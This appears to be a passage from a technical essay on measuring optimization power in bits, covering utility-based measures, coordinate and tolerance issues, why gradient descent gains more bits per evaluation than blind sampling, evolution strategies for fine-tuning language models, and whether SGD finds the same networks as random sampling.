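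Shifting or rescaling *u* leaves the count unchanged, but the count depends on the utility of the worst outcome, even if that outcome never happens. If four equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the best accounts for half the total and has a count of 1 bit. Adding a fifth outcome with probability zero and utility −1,000 reduces the best outcome's share to 1,003/4,006 and raises its count to about 2 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* says that such an addition can make the count arbitrarily low, but it actually raises the count. As the added outcome gets worse, the differences among the real ones matter less, and the count rises towards Yudkowsky's original one.

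The formula also fails in the case that motivated it. With three outcomes, the worst contributes nothing to either sum, so the second-best always scores zero, however good it is. The best scores 0.93 bits if the utilities are 0, 9 and 10 but only 0.14 bits if they are 0, 1 and 10, so it scores lower when it is much better than the other two. Measuring utility from the baseline average instead of the worst outcome doesn't work either, because the denominator is then zero.

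Wentworth approached the problem through data compression. An efficient code gives short strings to likely outcomes: if it is built for a distribution *q*, outcome *x* takes −log₂ *q*(*x*) bits. Wentworth showed that any utility function on a finite set of outcomes can be turned into such a distribution. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel write it as *q*(*x*) = 2^*u*(*x*)/*Z*, where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. If an action leads to the distribution *Q*, the average code length is

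$$-\mathbb{E}_Q[\log_2 q(x)] = \log_2 Z - \mathbb{E}_Q[u].$$

Maximizing expected utility is therefore the same as minimizing the average description length, and each unit of expected utility shortens that length by one bit. But the unit is arbitrary, so an action that raises expected utility by 3 saves 3 bits, and the same action saves 6 if we express the same preferences in units half the size.

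A commenter suggested that real systems have a scale, because they only optimize differences above a certain size, and was asked where one would find it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, estimate it from behaviour. They calculate how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given utility function, with whatever degree of consistency fits best, than by assuming that it chooses at random. A mouse that can go left or right scores 1 bit if it always goes to the cheese and 0.28 bits if it does so 80% of the time. Doubling the utility of cheese doesn't change the score, because the fitted scale halves. With a fixed scale, the same doubling would raise the score of the mouse that always chooses cheese from 0.82 to 0.97 bits.

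This solves the problem of units by instead measuring the evidence that a system is pursuing a goal. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, unless we add a minus sign for results worse than chance. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that the answer still depends on our ontology, the things we take the world to contain.

### What a utility-based measure has to look like

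In a follow-up, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wrote down what they wanted from a measure and worked out which formulas could satisfy it. Let *P* be the baseline, *Q* the distribution that results from an action, and *u* a utility function on a finite set of outcomes. The measure should:

1. vary continuously with *P*, *Q* and *u*;
2. stay the same if we multiply *u* by a positive number;
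3. stay the same if we add a constant to *u*;
4. equal zero whenever *Q* and *P* have the same expected utility;
5. be higher for an action with higher expected utility;
6. give a random mixture of two actions the corresponding average of their values.

A seventh, informal requirement is that the measure be "interesting and not weird". In particular, it shouldn't merely restate expected utility.

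They proved that a measure satisfies the first six requirements if and only if it is the expected value, under *Q*, of a version of *u* whose average under *P* is zero. A "version" here means *u* with a different zero and unit, and the choice has to depend continuously on *P* and on the preferences that *u* expresses. Written out, this is

$$\mathrm{OP}(P,Q,u) = a\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}_Q[u]-\mathbb{E}_P[u]\bigr),$$

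where *a* is a positive factor that may depend on *P* and *u* but not on *Q*.

In the proof, the sixth requirement makes the measure an average over *Q* of some value attached to each outcome. The fifth requires these values to rank all gambles exactly as *u* does. A theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern then implies that they equal *u* up to a positive factor and an additive constant. The fourth requirement fixes the constant.

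The result must be corrected to exclude utility functions that are the same for every outcome. Otherwise we could shrink any *u* towards a constant without changing the measure, and continuity would force the measure to be zero everywhere. With that exclusion, the first six requirements are compatible. For example, dividing the gain in expected utility by the difference between the best and worst utilities satisfies all six. So the impossibility arises when we add the seventh requirement, and whether a measure meets that one is a matter of judgment. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel call their theorem "moderately strong evidence", since some subtle choice of *a* might still prove interesting.

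A commenter on the earlier post had proposed replacing bits with either the number of standard deviations of improvement over the baseline or the share of the possible improvement achieved. Both have the form the theorem requires and are sensible ways to report a result, but neither measures how rare the result is.

*Optimisation Measures* also checks earlier proposals against the list:

| Proposal | Continuous | Ignores unit | Ignores zero point | Zero if no gain | Follows expected utility | Averages over mixtures |
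|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's count | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Share of expected utility | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Gain divided by size of baseline utility (after Altair) | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Garrabrant's least disturbance | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

Ties make Yudkowsky's count discontinuous. With eight equally likely outcomes, the second-best scores 2 bits. If the third-best gradually improves, the count stays at 2 until the two are equally good, when it drops to 1.42. The ratio based on Altair's idea has a different problem, which is that adding a constant to every utility changes it. Raising expected utility from 10 to 20 scores 1, but if we first add 90 to every utility, the same change is from 100 to 110 and scores 0.1.

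Garrabrant's proposal gives up the sixth requirement. It scores an action by the size of the smallest change to the baseline that would produce at least as much expected utility as the action did. An action that changes the world drastically for a slight gain therefore gets a low score. The size of a change is a KL divergence, averaged over the baseline instead of the optimized distribution. For losses, the proposal subtracts the size of the smallest change that would restore the original expected utility.

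The count depends heavily on the direction of the divergence. Suppose a good and a bad outcome are equally likely by default. If we average over the default distribution, raising the chance of the good outcome to 80% counts as 0.32 bits, raising it to 99% counts as 2.3 bits, and making it certain counts as infinitely many. If we average over the optimized distribution, as in the earlier sections, certainty counts as 1 bit, which agrees with Yudkowsky's count.

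One reader questioned whether the measure should follow expected utility. If someone who wants money can either take a menial job or get away with an armed robbery, and the job pays more, then the job has more optimization power under the fifth requirement, even though the robbery is presumably harder. The authors replied that difficulty is a reasonable thing to measure, but that one might also want to count only useful optimization. *Optimisation Measures* ends with doubts about the project. Utility may already be the right measure of optimization, or, as Altair argues, optimization may only need an ordering. A search guided by an analogy with information theory may also fail without a clear use for the result.

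### Coordinates and tolerances

For continuous outcomes, the count under a uniform baseline depends on which variable we use to describe the outcomes. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 10 centimetres, larger cubes are better, and one comes out at 9 centimetres. If all side lengths are equally likely, a tenth of cubes are at least this large, which gives 3.3 bits. If all volumes are equally likely, 27% are, which gives 1.9 bits.

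The difference can be much larger on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a chemist purifies a substance until the impurity is one part in a thousand. If every impurity fraction between zero and one is equally likely, the result counts as about 10 bits. If instead the logarithm of the impurity fraction is uniform between one in a million and one, half of all samples are at least as pure, and the same result counts as 1 bit.

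Changing coordinates does not change the count if we convert the probabilities to match. The chance that the factory makes a cube of at least 9 centimetres is the same whether we record its side or its volume. A problem arises only when we call a distribution "uniform" without a reason to prefer one description, and this is again a problem of choosing the baseline. The same problem arises with neural networks, because we can compare them by their weights or by their behaviour.

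Commenters on Yudkowsky's *Optimization* argued about whether better coordinates could make the count track difficulty. Shane Legg pointed out that a tiny target in a huge space is trivial to find if a smooth slope leads to it, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the slopes lead away from it. Another commenter suggested transforming the hard space into the easy one's coordinates before comparing targets. Legg answered that we could list all the points from best to worst, but constructing that list already amounts to solving the problem. A transformation that makes every problem easy therefore can't be used to test an optimizer.

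Continuous outcomes also need a tolerance. If the aim is to stop a cart exactly halfway along a one-metre rail, and every position is equally likely by default, a perfect stop has probability zero and counts as infinitely many bits. Stopping within a millimetre counts as 9 bits, and within a micrometre as 19. In a space with *d* coordinates that all matter, halving the permitted error in each adds about *d* bits. With a million coordinates, each halving adds about a million bits, so the count may depend more on the precision of the measurement than on the optimizer.

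Armstrong got a similar infinity when he tried to include gambles among the outcomes. Achieving the best of eight equally likely outcomes counts as 3 bits. If we also treat every mixture of the eight as an outcome and spread the baseline evenly over all the mixtures, getting the best outcome with certainty is a single point with probability zero, so the count rises from 3 bits to infinity.

### Power, effort and resources

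Even with these choices settled, the count doesn't measure how much computation the search takes. Armstrong first complained in *How to measure optimisation power* that the standard explanation, in terms of "a million random tries", leaves "try" undefined. A commenter there compared finding the number that, added to *x*, gives *z* with finding values that make a logical formula true, which no known method does quickly for every formula. We can set up both tasks so that exactly one of 2^300 candidates works. Both solutions then carry 300 bits, although a pocket calculator program can do the first task.

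Armstrong defended the measure against the charge that it favours exhaustive search. If someone is going to smash an AI within a year, and a slow search would produce nothing by then, the AI scores zero. On this view the count belongs to a whole system, including its hardware, power supply and deadline, and the objection applies only if we try to score an algorithm in the abstract. Armstrong accepted that this makes a foolish king a stronger optimizer than a brilliant peasant. But he also noticed that a system trying to write a sonnet gets a higher count than the same system trying to write one in the Andromeda galaxy, even though the second might be more dangerous.

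A later commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* distinguished power from effort. We observe power from outside, through a mind's effects on the world, regardless of how it searches. Effort, or "optimization pressure", depends on the search method and is roughly the number of rounds multiplied by the resources each round uses. For best-of-*n* sampling, the effort count log₂ *n* approximates power only because the number of blind samples determines the expected power.

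Yudkowsky separates power from intelligence. In a comment under *Optimization*, he wrote that cutting off a person's limbs reduces their power, but that someone who could still shape the world as they wanted without them would have to be very intelligent. He divides power by the resources used, and by that measure evolution is stupid, because engineers need vastly less time and material.

The economist Robin Hanson objected that simply dividing bits by resources makes little sense, and Yudkowsky largely agreed in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008). Suppose one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion arithmetic operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion. The ratios are equal, but the second mind is probably much better designed. Resources also come in different kinds, and it isn't clear how much memory should count as one unit of processing. Using market prices only passes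 that question on to the people who set them. Hanson proposed using a production function, which describes how output depends on each input, and looking at how output changes as inputs grow. Yudkowsky doubted that dividing one small change by another was much less naive. He was prepared to settle for a partial ordering, in which one optimizer beats another if it does better with the same resources. He expected that human engineers would overwhelmingly outdo biology if they had evolution's 3.85 billion years and 10^44 experiments.

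Dovetail, a research group that studies the theory of agents, defines "optimization power" in its glossary entry *Optimization* as optimization per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics. The phrase can therefore refer either to a number of bits or to a rate.

Dividing bits by the number of evaluations is misleading because the ratio falls as blind sampling continues, even though the method hasn't changed. About a thousand draws give 10 bits, or a hundredth of a bit per draw, while a million draws give 20 bits, or a fifty-thousandth of a bit per draw. Subtracting the logarithm of the number of evaluations from the bits avoids this. Best-of-*n* sampling then stays at about 0.8 bits for any large *n*, and a method that reaches 300 bits after a million evaluations has a score of 280.

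## How gradient descent gets more bits from each evaluation

A blind search through a million candidates yields about 20 bits. Gradient descent can gain thousands of bits in ten steps because the sampling model's assumptions do not hold for it.

| Blind sampling | Gradient descent |
|---|---|
| Each draw is independent of the others | Each point lies one step from the previous one |
| The baseline stays the same throughout | The region within reach moves with the current point |
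| A draw yields one number, its score, and only afterwards | The slope at a point predicts which neighbours score better before anyone tries them |
| Losing candidates have no further use | Every point on the path, good or bad, supplies the direction of the next step |

The two methods still share one limitation, which is that both get information about the score only from the points they visit.

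### Ten steps down a round bowl

Suppose we want to minimize an error equal to half the squared distance to a best point *x*\*, so that it forms a round bowl in *d* dimensions:

$$E(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|x - x^*\|^2.$$

The baseline is the uniform distribution over a ball of radius 1 around *x*\*. A smaller ball of radius *r* fills a fraction *r*^*d* of that volume, so a point at distance *r* from *x*\* has *d* log₂(1/*r*) bits.

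The gradient at *x* is *x* − *x*\*, which points directly away from the bottom, and its length is the distance to the bottom. Gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the learning rate η and subtracts the result from *x*, so each step multiplies the distance by 1 − η. With η = ½, each step halves the distance, which shrinks the share of the ball that does at least as well by a factor of 2^*d* and gains *d* bits.

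In 1,000 dimensions, ten such steps reduce the distance by a factor of 1,024 and gain 10,000 bits. Random sampling would need about 2^10,000 draws to do as well. The best of a million draws would be less than 2% closer to the bottom than a typical draw, because nearly all the volume of a 1,000-dimensional ball lies close to its surface.

The learning rate of ½ is arbitrary. With η = 1, gradient descent reaches the bottom in one step and gains infinitely many bits, because the bowl is so simple that its gradient at any point gives the exact location of the minimum.

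### Less convenient landscapes

Most bowls are steeper in some directions than in others. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 directions are steep, the other 500 are a hundred times flatter, and both groups contribute equally to the error at the start. A learning rate that halves the steep coordinates at each step shrinks the flat ones by only 0.5%. A learning rate that halved the flat coordinates would move the steep ones to the other side of the minimum, 49 times as far from it as they were before the step.

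For a bowl of any proportions, the volume with an error of at most *e* grows as *e*^(*d*/2), so reducing the error from *e*₀ to *e*₁ gains (*d*/2) log₂(*e*₀/*e*₁) bits. In the stretched bowl, ten steps with the safe learning rate reduce the error by a factor of about 2.2 and gain about 570 bits instead of 10,000. Most of the gain comes from the steep directions in the first few steps. Afterwards, each step adds about 7 bits.

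If we measured the flat coordinates in units ten times as large, this bowl would be round again and gradient descent would get the full 1,000 bits per step. The efficiency of gradient descent therefore depends on the choice of units, whereas best-of-*n* sampling from a given baseline does equally well in any units.

Many landscapes also have several low points, and gradient descent usually ends in whichever one lies downhill from its start. Suppose a space is split evenly between two bowls, and 1% of the deeper bowl's volume lies below the floor of the shallower one. Then 0.5% of the whole space is better than the bottom of the shallower bowl, so a run that starts there can't score more than about 7.6 bits, however many times it halves its distance to the bottom.

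We can't tell this from the path. Manheim (2019), in *What does Optimization Mean, Again?*, thought that a coarse search that found the better region was clearly more powerful than a fine one that missed it, but did not know how to capture that. In this example the bit count captures it, because every point in the better region scores more than 7.6 bits. But to calculate the count, we need to know the half of the landscape that the run never visited. Best-of-*n* sampling avoids this problem because the rank of its winner has the same distribution on every landscape without ties.

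As with the cart on its rail, the count needs a tolerance. In *Can we measure the difficulty of an optimization problem?*, Alpcan, Everitt and Hutter divide the space into small cubes. If the score changes by at most *k* per unit of distance, cubes with sides of δ/*k* are small enough to guarantee an answer within δ of the best. If we know nothing in advance about which cube contains the optimum, the number of bits gained by finding it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of cubes. With 1,000 coordinates between 0 and 1 and cubes with sides of 1/1,024, this is again 10,000 bits.

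Computer arithmetic also sets a tolerance, because its precision is finite. A thousand 32-bit coordinates can distinguish at most 2^32,000 points, so no search can achieve more than 32,000 bits of optimization against a uniform baseline over those points.

### Where the bits come from

When the score is an unknown function, the information a search receives limits how many bits it can gain. Suppose the search receives only yes-or-no answers to the question "Is *x* better than *y*?" After *k* questions, there are 2^*k* possible sequences of answers. If we fix the algorithm, including any random numbers it will use, each sequence leads to one final candidate, so the algorithm can return only one of at most 2^*k* candidates.

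Now suppose the location of the target is random, so that any candidate chosen in advance has a chance of at most 2^−*b* of carrying *b* bits or more. The union bound states that the chance of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. The chance that any of the 2^*k* candidates carries at least *k* + *m* bits is therefore at most

$$2^k \times 2^{-(k+m)} = 2^{-m}.$$

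A search with *k* comparisons gains more than *k* + 10 bits in fewer than one run in a thousand, and at most *k* + 1.44 bits on average. With no comparisons, the second limit is 1.44 bits, which equals the average gain from a single random draw.

Best-of-*n* sampling falls far below the limit. Choosing the best of 1,024 candidates takes 1,023 comparisons and yields 10.8 bits of optimization on average. Most of the comparisons have predictable results. For example, the thousandth draw has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of beating the current best. All 1,023 results together contain only about 43 bits of information.

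On a round bowl, well-chosen comparisons come close to the limit of one bit each. Comparing the heights of two points shows which side of the plane midway between them the bottom is on. With 1,000 coordinates, one well-placed comparison per coordinate halves the possible range of every coordinate, so 1,000 comparisons gain about 1,000 bits.

*Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) proves a similar limit on the error. With *T* comparisons in *d* dimensions, no method can guarantee an expected error below *c*₁ exp(−*c*₂*T*/*d*), for constants *c*₁ and *c*₂. The proof uses functions shaped like round bowls, with their minima at evenly spaced points. The number of bits grows as *d*/2 times the logarithm of the factor by which the error falls, so this limit also allows only a constant number of bits per comparison.

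Their limit also covers comparisons that are sometimes wrong, provided that they are right with a fixed probability above one half. Noisy measurements are worse, because mistakes become more likely as the two scores get closer. The guaranteed error can then fall only as √(*d*/*T*), and each doubling of *T* adds at most about *d*/4 bits. Bits therefore grow logarithmically with *T*, as they do with *n* in best-of-*n*, but each doubling adds far more bits when *d* is large. Noisy gradients are better, with an error that falls as 1/*T*. To reduce the error a hundredfold, a gradient method needs about 100 times as many steps, while a method that uses only noisy scores needs 10,000 times as many evaluations.

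Exact scores aren't limited to one bit per answer, because a number can carry many bits. If we know a bowl is perfectly round, we can calculate the position of its bottom from *d* + 1 exact scores. Knowing the formula for the score can help even more. Alpcan and colleagues give the example of maximizing 3*x*² + *x* between −1 and 1 to a precision of 0.001. Finding the right cell among 2,000 takes about 11 bits, but calculus leaves only three candidates to check: the two ends and the point where the slope is zero. Checking the same three candidates would also give the answer to a precision of one billionth, or about 31 bits.

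A gradient consists of *d* numbers, one for each coordinate. The crudest way to get it is by finite differences. You evaluate the score at the current point, then again after slightly shifting each coordinate in turn, which takes *d* + 1 evaluations. Manheim imagines doing this with rockets, by building many that each differ slightly from the original. On the round bowl, a halving step gains *d* bits for *d* + 1 evaluations, which is again about one bit per evaluation.

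Backpropagation computes all *d* slopes of the gradient using a small multiple of the compute needed for one evaluation. It works backwards through the calculation that produced the score, applying the chain rule of calculus at each stage. If that multiple is three, ten steps on the 1,000-dimensional bowl take as much compute as 30 evaluations and gain about 330 bits per evaluation. The extra bits come from the internal structure of the calculation, which a search that uses only scores cannot exploit.

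Between these extremes, a search can move along random directions. If it goes to the lowest point along a random line, it removes on average only 1/*d* of the squared distance to the bottom. That improvement amounts to about 0.72 bits, whatever the number of dimensions *d*.

| Method | Cost of halving the distance on a round bowl in 1,000 dimensions |
|---|---|
| Blind sampling | about 2^1,000 draws |
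| Well-placed comparisons | 1,000 comparisons |
| Best point along random lines | about 1,400 lines |
| Gradient by finite differences | 1,001 evaluations |
| Gradient by backpropagation | the equivalent of a few evaluations |

The advantage of gradients is not limited to round bowls. Kerger (2026), in *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization*, considers all convex functions (roughly, bowls of any shape, including ones with sharp creases) whose slope never exceeds 1, on a ball of radius 1. To guarantee an error of order 1/√*d*, a method that receives gradients needs about *d* queries. A deterministic method that receives only exact scores needs about *d*², ignoring logarithmic factors, even with unlimited memory and computing time. In the worst case, then, a gradient is worth roughly *d* scores. (OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol Pro found the proof, and Kerger published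 a version for the proof checker Lean.)

But gradients help only when going downhill leads to a good solution. If the target is a narrow hole in a flat plain, all *d* components of the gradient are zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent does no better than its random starting point.

### Directions from random perturbations

Evolution strategies estimate a good direction from random changes, without backpropagation. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used such a method to fine-tune all the weights of large language models, that is, to train already capable models further on a particular task. Each round adds random noise vectors ε₁ to ε_*N* to the weights θ, producing *N* variants of the model. The method scores every variant and standardizes the scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then averages the noise vectors, with each standardized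 score *Z* as the weight:

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\varepsilon_i.$$

The step size α controls how far the weights move. A variant with a below-average score has a negative *Z*, so the update moves away from its noise vector, whereas best-of-*n* would discard that variant.

Qiu and colleagues used only 30 variants per round, on models with up to 8 billion weights. The models had to solve Countdown puzzles by combining given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. They compared evolution strategies with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods for language models, and gave every method the same number of scored training examples. They tuned the reinforcement learning settings separately for each model but used a single setting for evolution strategies.

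| Model | Before (%) | PPO (%) | GRPO, better of two versions (%) | Evolution strategies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 35.3 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
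| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Evolution strategies raised accuracy by 36 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for PPO and 21 for GRPO. In most cases they needed less than a fifth of the training examples to match reinforcement learning. These results come from a single kind of puzzle. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) tested a faster version on other reasoning tasks and made the more modest claim that it was competitive with GRPO.

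The small number of variants was a surprise because, according to Qiu and colleagues, earlier work had used populations of 10,000 or more for networks with at most a few million weights, though Sarkar and colleagues give a maximum of 1,440 for an influential 2017 study that Qiu and colleagues include in that figure. Qiu and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning might depend on only a few directions in weight space. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta had found that adjusting a small number of suitably chosen coordinates can work as well as adjusting all the weights (*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, 2020).

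*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) explains this in more detail. On a straight slope, a variant's standardized score is how far its noise vector points uphill. Vectors that point uphill get positive weights, and vectors that point downhill get negative weights, which reverse them, so both kinds push the model uphill. The expected uphill movement is α, however many variants there are. The sideways parts of the vectors are random and partly cancel, leaving a sideways movement of about α√(*d*/*N*).

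With 7 billion weights and 30 variants, the model moves about 15,000 times as far sideways as uphill. On a straight slope this would do no harm, but on a curved landscape it costs something. The expected improvement per round is approximately

$$\frac{\alpha\,G^2}{s} - \frac{\alpha^2 C}{2N}.$$

Here *G* is the steepness of the slope, and *C* is the downward curvature added up over all directions. The quantity *s* is the standard deviation of the variants' scores divided by the size of the noise added to each weight. Random error in the scores raises *s* most when the added noise is small, and curvature raises it most when the added noise is large. The number of variants, *N*, appears only in the last term, the penalty for moving sideways. Once *N* is large enough to make that term small, adding variants brings almost no improvement.

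Dailey and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-weight Qwen model learning to solve 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. As they added variants, the improvement per round rose and then levelled off at about 30, while the total movement kept shrinking. They also cite a measurement from *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), in which the distance the weights drifted over a whole training run was within a few percent of what a random walk would produce.

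For most of the training in the Sudoku runs, all 30 variants scored worse than the model they came from, but the weighted average of their noise vectors still improved it. Best-of-*n* could not have made this improvement, because the best of these 31 models was the original. In a space with billions of dimensions, random noise vectors have almost the same length, so curvature lowers every variant's score by a similar amount. Standardizing the scores removes this shared drop, and the remaining differences still indicate which directions are better.

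Smaller noise vectors produced more variants that beat the original model, but training was slower because the differences between variants were small compared with the random error in their scores. Very large vectors also worked badly, because a variant's score was then a poor guide to whether a short step in the same direction would help.

Dailey and colleagues also tried following only the best of the 30 noise vectors, scaled down to the length of a usual update. The model improved, but less than with the weighted average. One reason is that the weighted average also uses the other 29 vectors. On a straight slope, each vector's uphill component follows a standard normal distribution, and the largest of 30 averages 2.04. Scaled to the length of the averaged update, the best vector moves the model only 2.04/√30, or 37%, as far uphill.

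In the paper's own mathematical model, the expected update from this mechanism points along the gradient. The method therefore looks more like very noisy gradient descent on a landscape that tolerates noise than like the paradigm shift in optimization that the paper describes.

Researchers disagree about how far the result extends. *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that direct evolution strategies become "ineffective and unstable" at the scale of language models, because the number of variants grows far more slowly than the number of weights. It therefore searches a smaller space built from directions that already reduce the error. The successful runs with 30 variants count against the general claim, although small populations sometimes fail. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model with 0.5 billion weights was trained on school mathematics problems. It got worse late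 in training with 8 or 16 variants but kept improving with 32 or 64. For models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, the results differed much less between 16, 32 and 64 variants.

Some of these failures may come from how the method standardizes scores. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) turned standardization off and got improvements with just two variants, in a setting where the standardized version stalled or got worse. They do not claim that two variants are always enough.

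Training a language model from scratch, however, seems to need large populations. Sarkar and colleagues concluded this after trying population sizes from 2 to 1,048,576.

The union bound suggests why fine-tuning is easier. A run of 500 rounds with 30 variants each, as in the Sudoku experiment, returns 15,000 scores. Even if every score is a 32-bit number, there are at most 2^480,000 possible lists of scores. If we picked one of these lists without looking at the task, the update formula would produce a random walk away from the original weights. So if training usually succeeds, such a random walk must reach an equally good model at least about once in 2^480,000 tries.

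Against that baseline, the fine-tuned model carries at most about 480,000 bits, or one bit for every 14,600 weights. A halving step on a round bowl with as many dimensions would gain 7 billion bits. The fine-tuned model's low figure fits with *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026), which found that large pretrained models have so many improved versions nearby that random guessing finds some.

### Search time and extreme results

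In the sampling model, a longer search produces a more extreme winner. Manheim argues that a long search alone is not evidence of an extreme result, because the problem may just be hard or the method inefficient. The results on the two bowls support his argument. Thirty random draws yield less than 6 bits on average, while ten gradient steps, which take about as much computation, yield 10,000 bits on the round bowl and about 570 on the stretched one.

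He suggests looking instead for scores that are extreme compared with most of the space, or for unusually large or small inputs. Yudkowsky's formula measures something close to the first of these, so the criticism applies less to the bit count than to the number of draws.

In the comments, John Maxwell gave the example of early stopping, in which engineers end training before the error on the training data stops falling. This often makes a network work better on new data, perhaps because long optimization tends to end on a tall, narrow peak. The example shows that search time can matter when we compare shorter and longer runs of one method on one problem, but it doesn't give us a way to convert search time into bits across different methods.

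Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked why not use entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. Training narrows the distribution of a network's weights, and Steiner proposed using that narrowing as the amount of optimization. This works perfectly on the round bowl. If many runs start at points spread over the ball, each halving step shrinks the region they occupy by a factor of 2^*d*, so the entropy falls by *d* bits.

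In general, though, entropy doesn't depend on the score. A faulty program that set every network to the same useless weights would narrow the distribution as much as good training. Entropy can also miss an improvement, because exponential tilting can raise the average of a normally distributed score without narrowing the distribution of scores. KL divergence from the baseline would reflect the tilting, but it would also be high for the faulty program.

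Steiner asked Manheim whether he had cases like these in mind. Manheim replied that he could easily find examples of both kinds, but that they reflect how well an algorithm suits a particular space. His main objection was that the entropy of an algorithm's output is not comparable with the quantity Yudkowsky defined over states, so it doesn't offer a straightforward way to compare different types of optimizer.

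The difference matters most for a single training run, which ends at one point and has no spread to measure. That point still has a rank, and for a neural network we could in principle find it by measuring how often randomly drawn weights do at least as well.

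## Whether training lands where random sampling would

Random sampling might predict what training finds, even though it could never train a modern neural network from scratch. Sampling here means drawing weights at random until a network fits its training data. If gradient descent found the same kinds of networks, we could reason about its results as though they came from sampling, and the two methods would differ only in how much compute they need.

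Training and random sampling could find different networks, because many networks fit the same data. A network with more weights than training examples can label all of those examples correctly and still fail on new ones. Networks trained with gradient descent usually *generalize*, meaning they do well on new examples. Researchers disagree about how much of this comes from the optimizer and how much from the space of networks it searches.

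### The volume hypothesis

*Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) proposed the volume hypothesis, which is that networks that generalize well occupy much more of weight space than networks that fit the training data but fail on new data. If so, any method that sampled uniformly from the networks that fit the training data would nearly always pick one that generalizes well.

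In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) distinguish several versions of the hypothesis that training lands where random sampling would. The strongest is that training samples from the Bayesian posterior. Let *P*(θ) be the baseline density of the weights θ, usually the distribution of a network's random starting weights. Let *L*(θ) be the loss, the error on the training data that gradient descent reduces. The posterior density is proportional to *P*(θ)*e*^(−*L*(θ)), which is exponential tilting with −*L* as the score. If the posterior described training exactly, training would not change the relative probabilities of networks with the same loss, and good generalization would come entirely from the abundance of networks that generalize well.

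Scherlis and Belrose think this version is probably false for real networks, because it fails even in a single bowl. In the stretched bowl from the previous section, where half of the directions are a hundred times flatter than the rest, Bayesian sampling with a broad baseline would spread the weights ten times as widely along the flat directions as along the steep ones. By the time gradient descent has shrunk the spread of many random starting points a thousandfold in the steep directions, it has shrunk the spread in the flat ones by only about 7%, leaving it more than 900 times as wide. Random noise in the gradients could correct this if it were equally strong in every direction, but in practice it is stronger in the steep ones.

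They find a weaker version, the basin volume hypothesis, more plausible. Under this hypothesis, the chance that training ends in a basin (a whole region of low loss) is proportional to the basin's baseline probability, whatever happens inside the basin.

We can also measure how far an optimizer departs from sampling. For two regions *A* and *B* that fit the training data equally well,

$$\log_2\frac{P_{\text{train}}(A)}{P_{\text{train}}(B)} = \log_2\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} + \log_2\frac{f_A}{f_B},$$

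where *f* is the average factor by which training has multiplied the baseline density in each region. Sampling would give the volume ratio *P*(*A*)/*P*(*B*), and the optimizer's own preference is *f*ₐ/*f*ᵦ. If good networks filled 2^1,000 times as much space as overfit ones, an optimizer could have a strong taste for overfit networks and still almost never find one.

### How often training finds each function

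Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, ran an early test that compared training with random sampling function by function. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to separate even digits from odd ones, using 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They defined the network's "function" as the list of labels it gave to 100 test images, so there were 2^100, or about 10^30, possible functions.

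They trained the network a million times with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples, and stopped each run once the network made no training errors. Drawing random networks until one fitted 10,000 images was infeasible, so they approximated that procedure with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that exactly matches random networks with infinitely wide layers, and drew a million functions from it.

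The two samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian process draws. A few tens of functions made up 90% of each sample. A shared function's frequencies in the two samples usually agreed to within a factor of ten, while the average probability of a function is about 10^−30. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. The frequencies also correlated well for image networks of other designs, for a network that classified film reviews, and for several variants of SGD.

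The neural tangent kernel approximates gradient descent by treating the network as infinitely wide and the steps as infinitely small. Surprisingly, it predicted SGD less well than the approximation of random sampling did. About a third of the SGD runs found functions that never appeared in its ten million draws.

The agreement is striking, but the test was coarse. A typical network got only one or two of the 100 images wrong. Mingard and colleagues found that some images were much harder than others and that errors on different images were nearly independent. Two methods can therefore agree about the frequency of whole functions just because they tend to misclassify the same images. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) also object that the approximation requires infinite width and so does not apply to practical networks.

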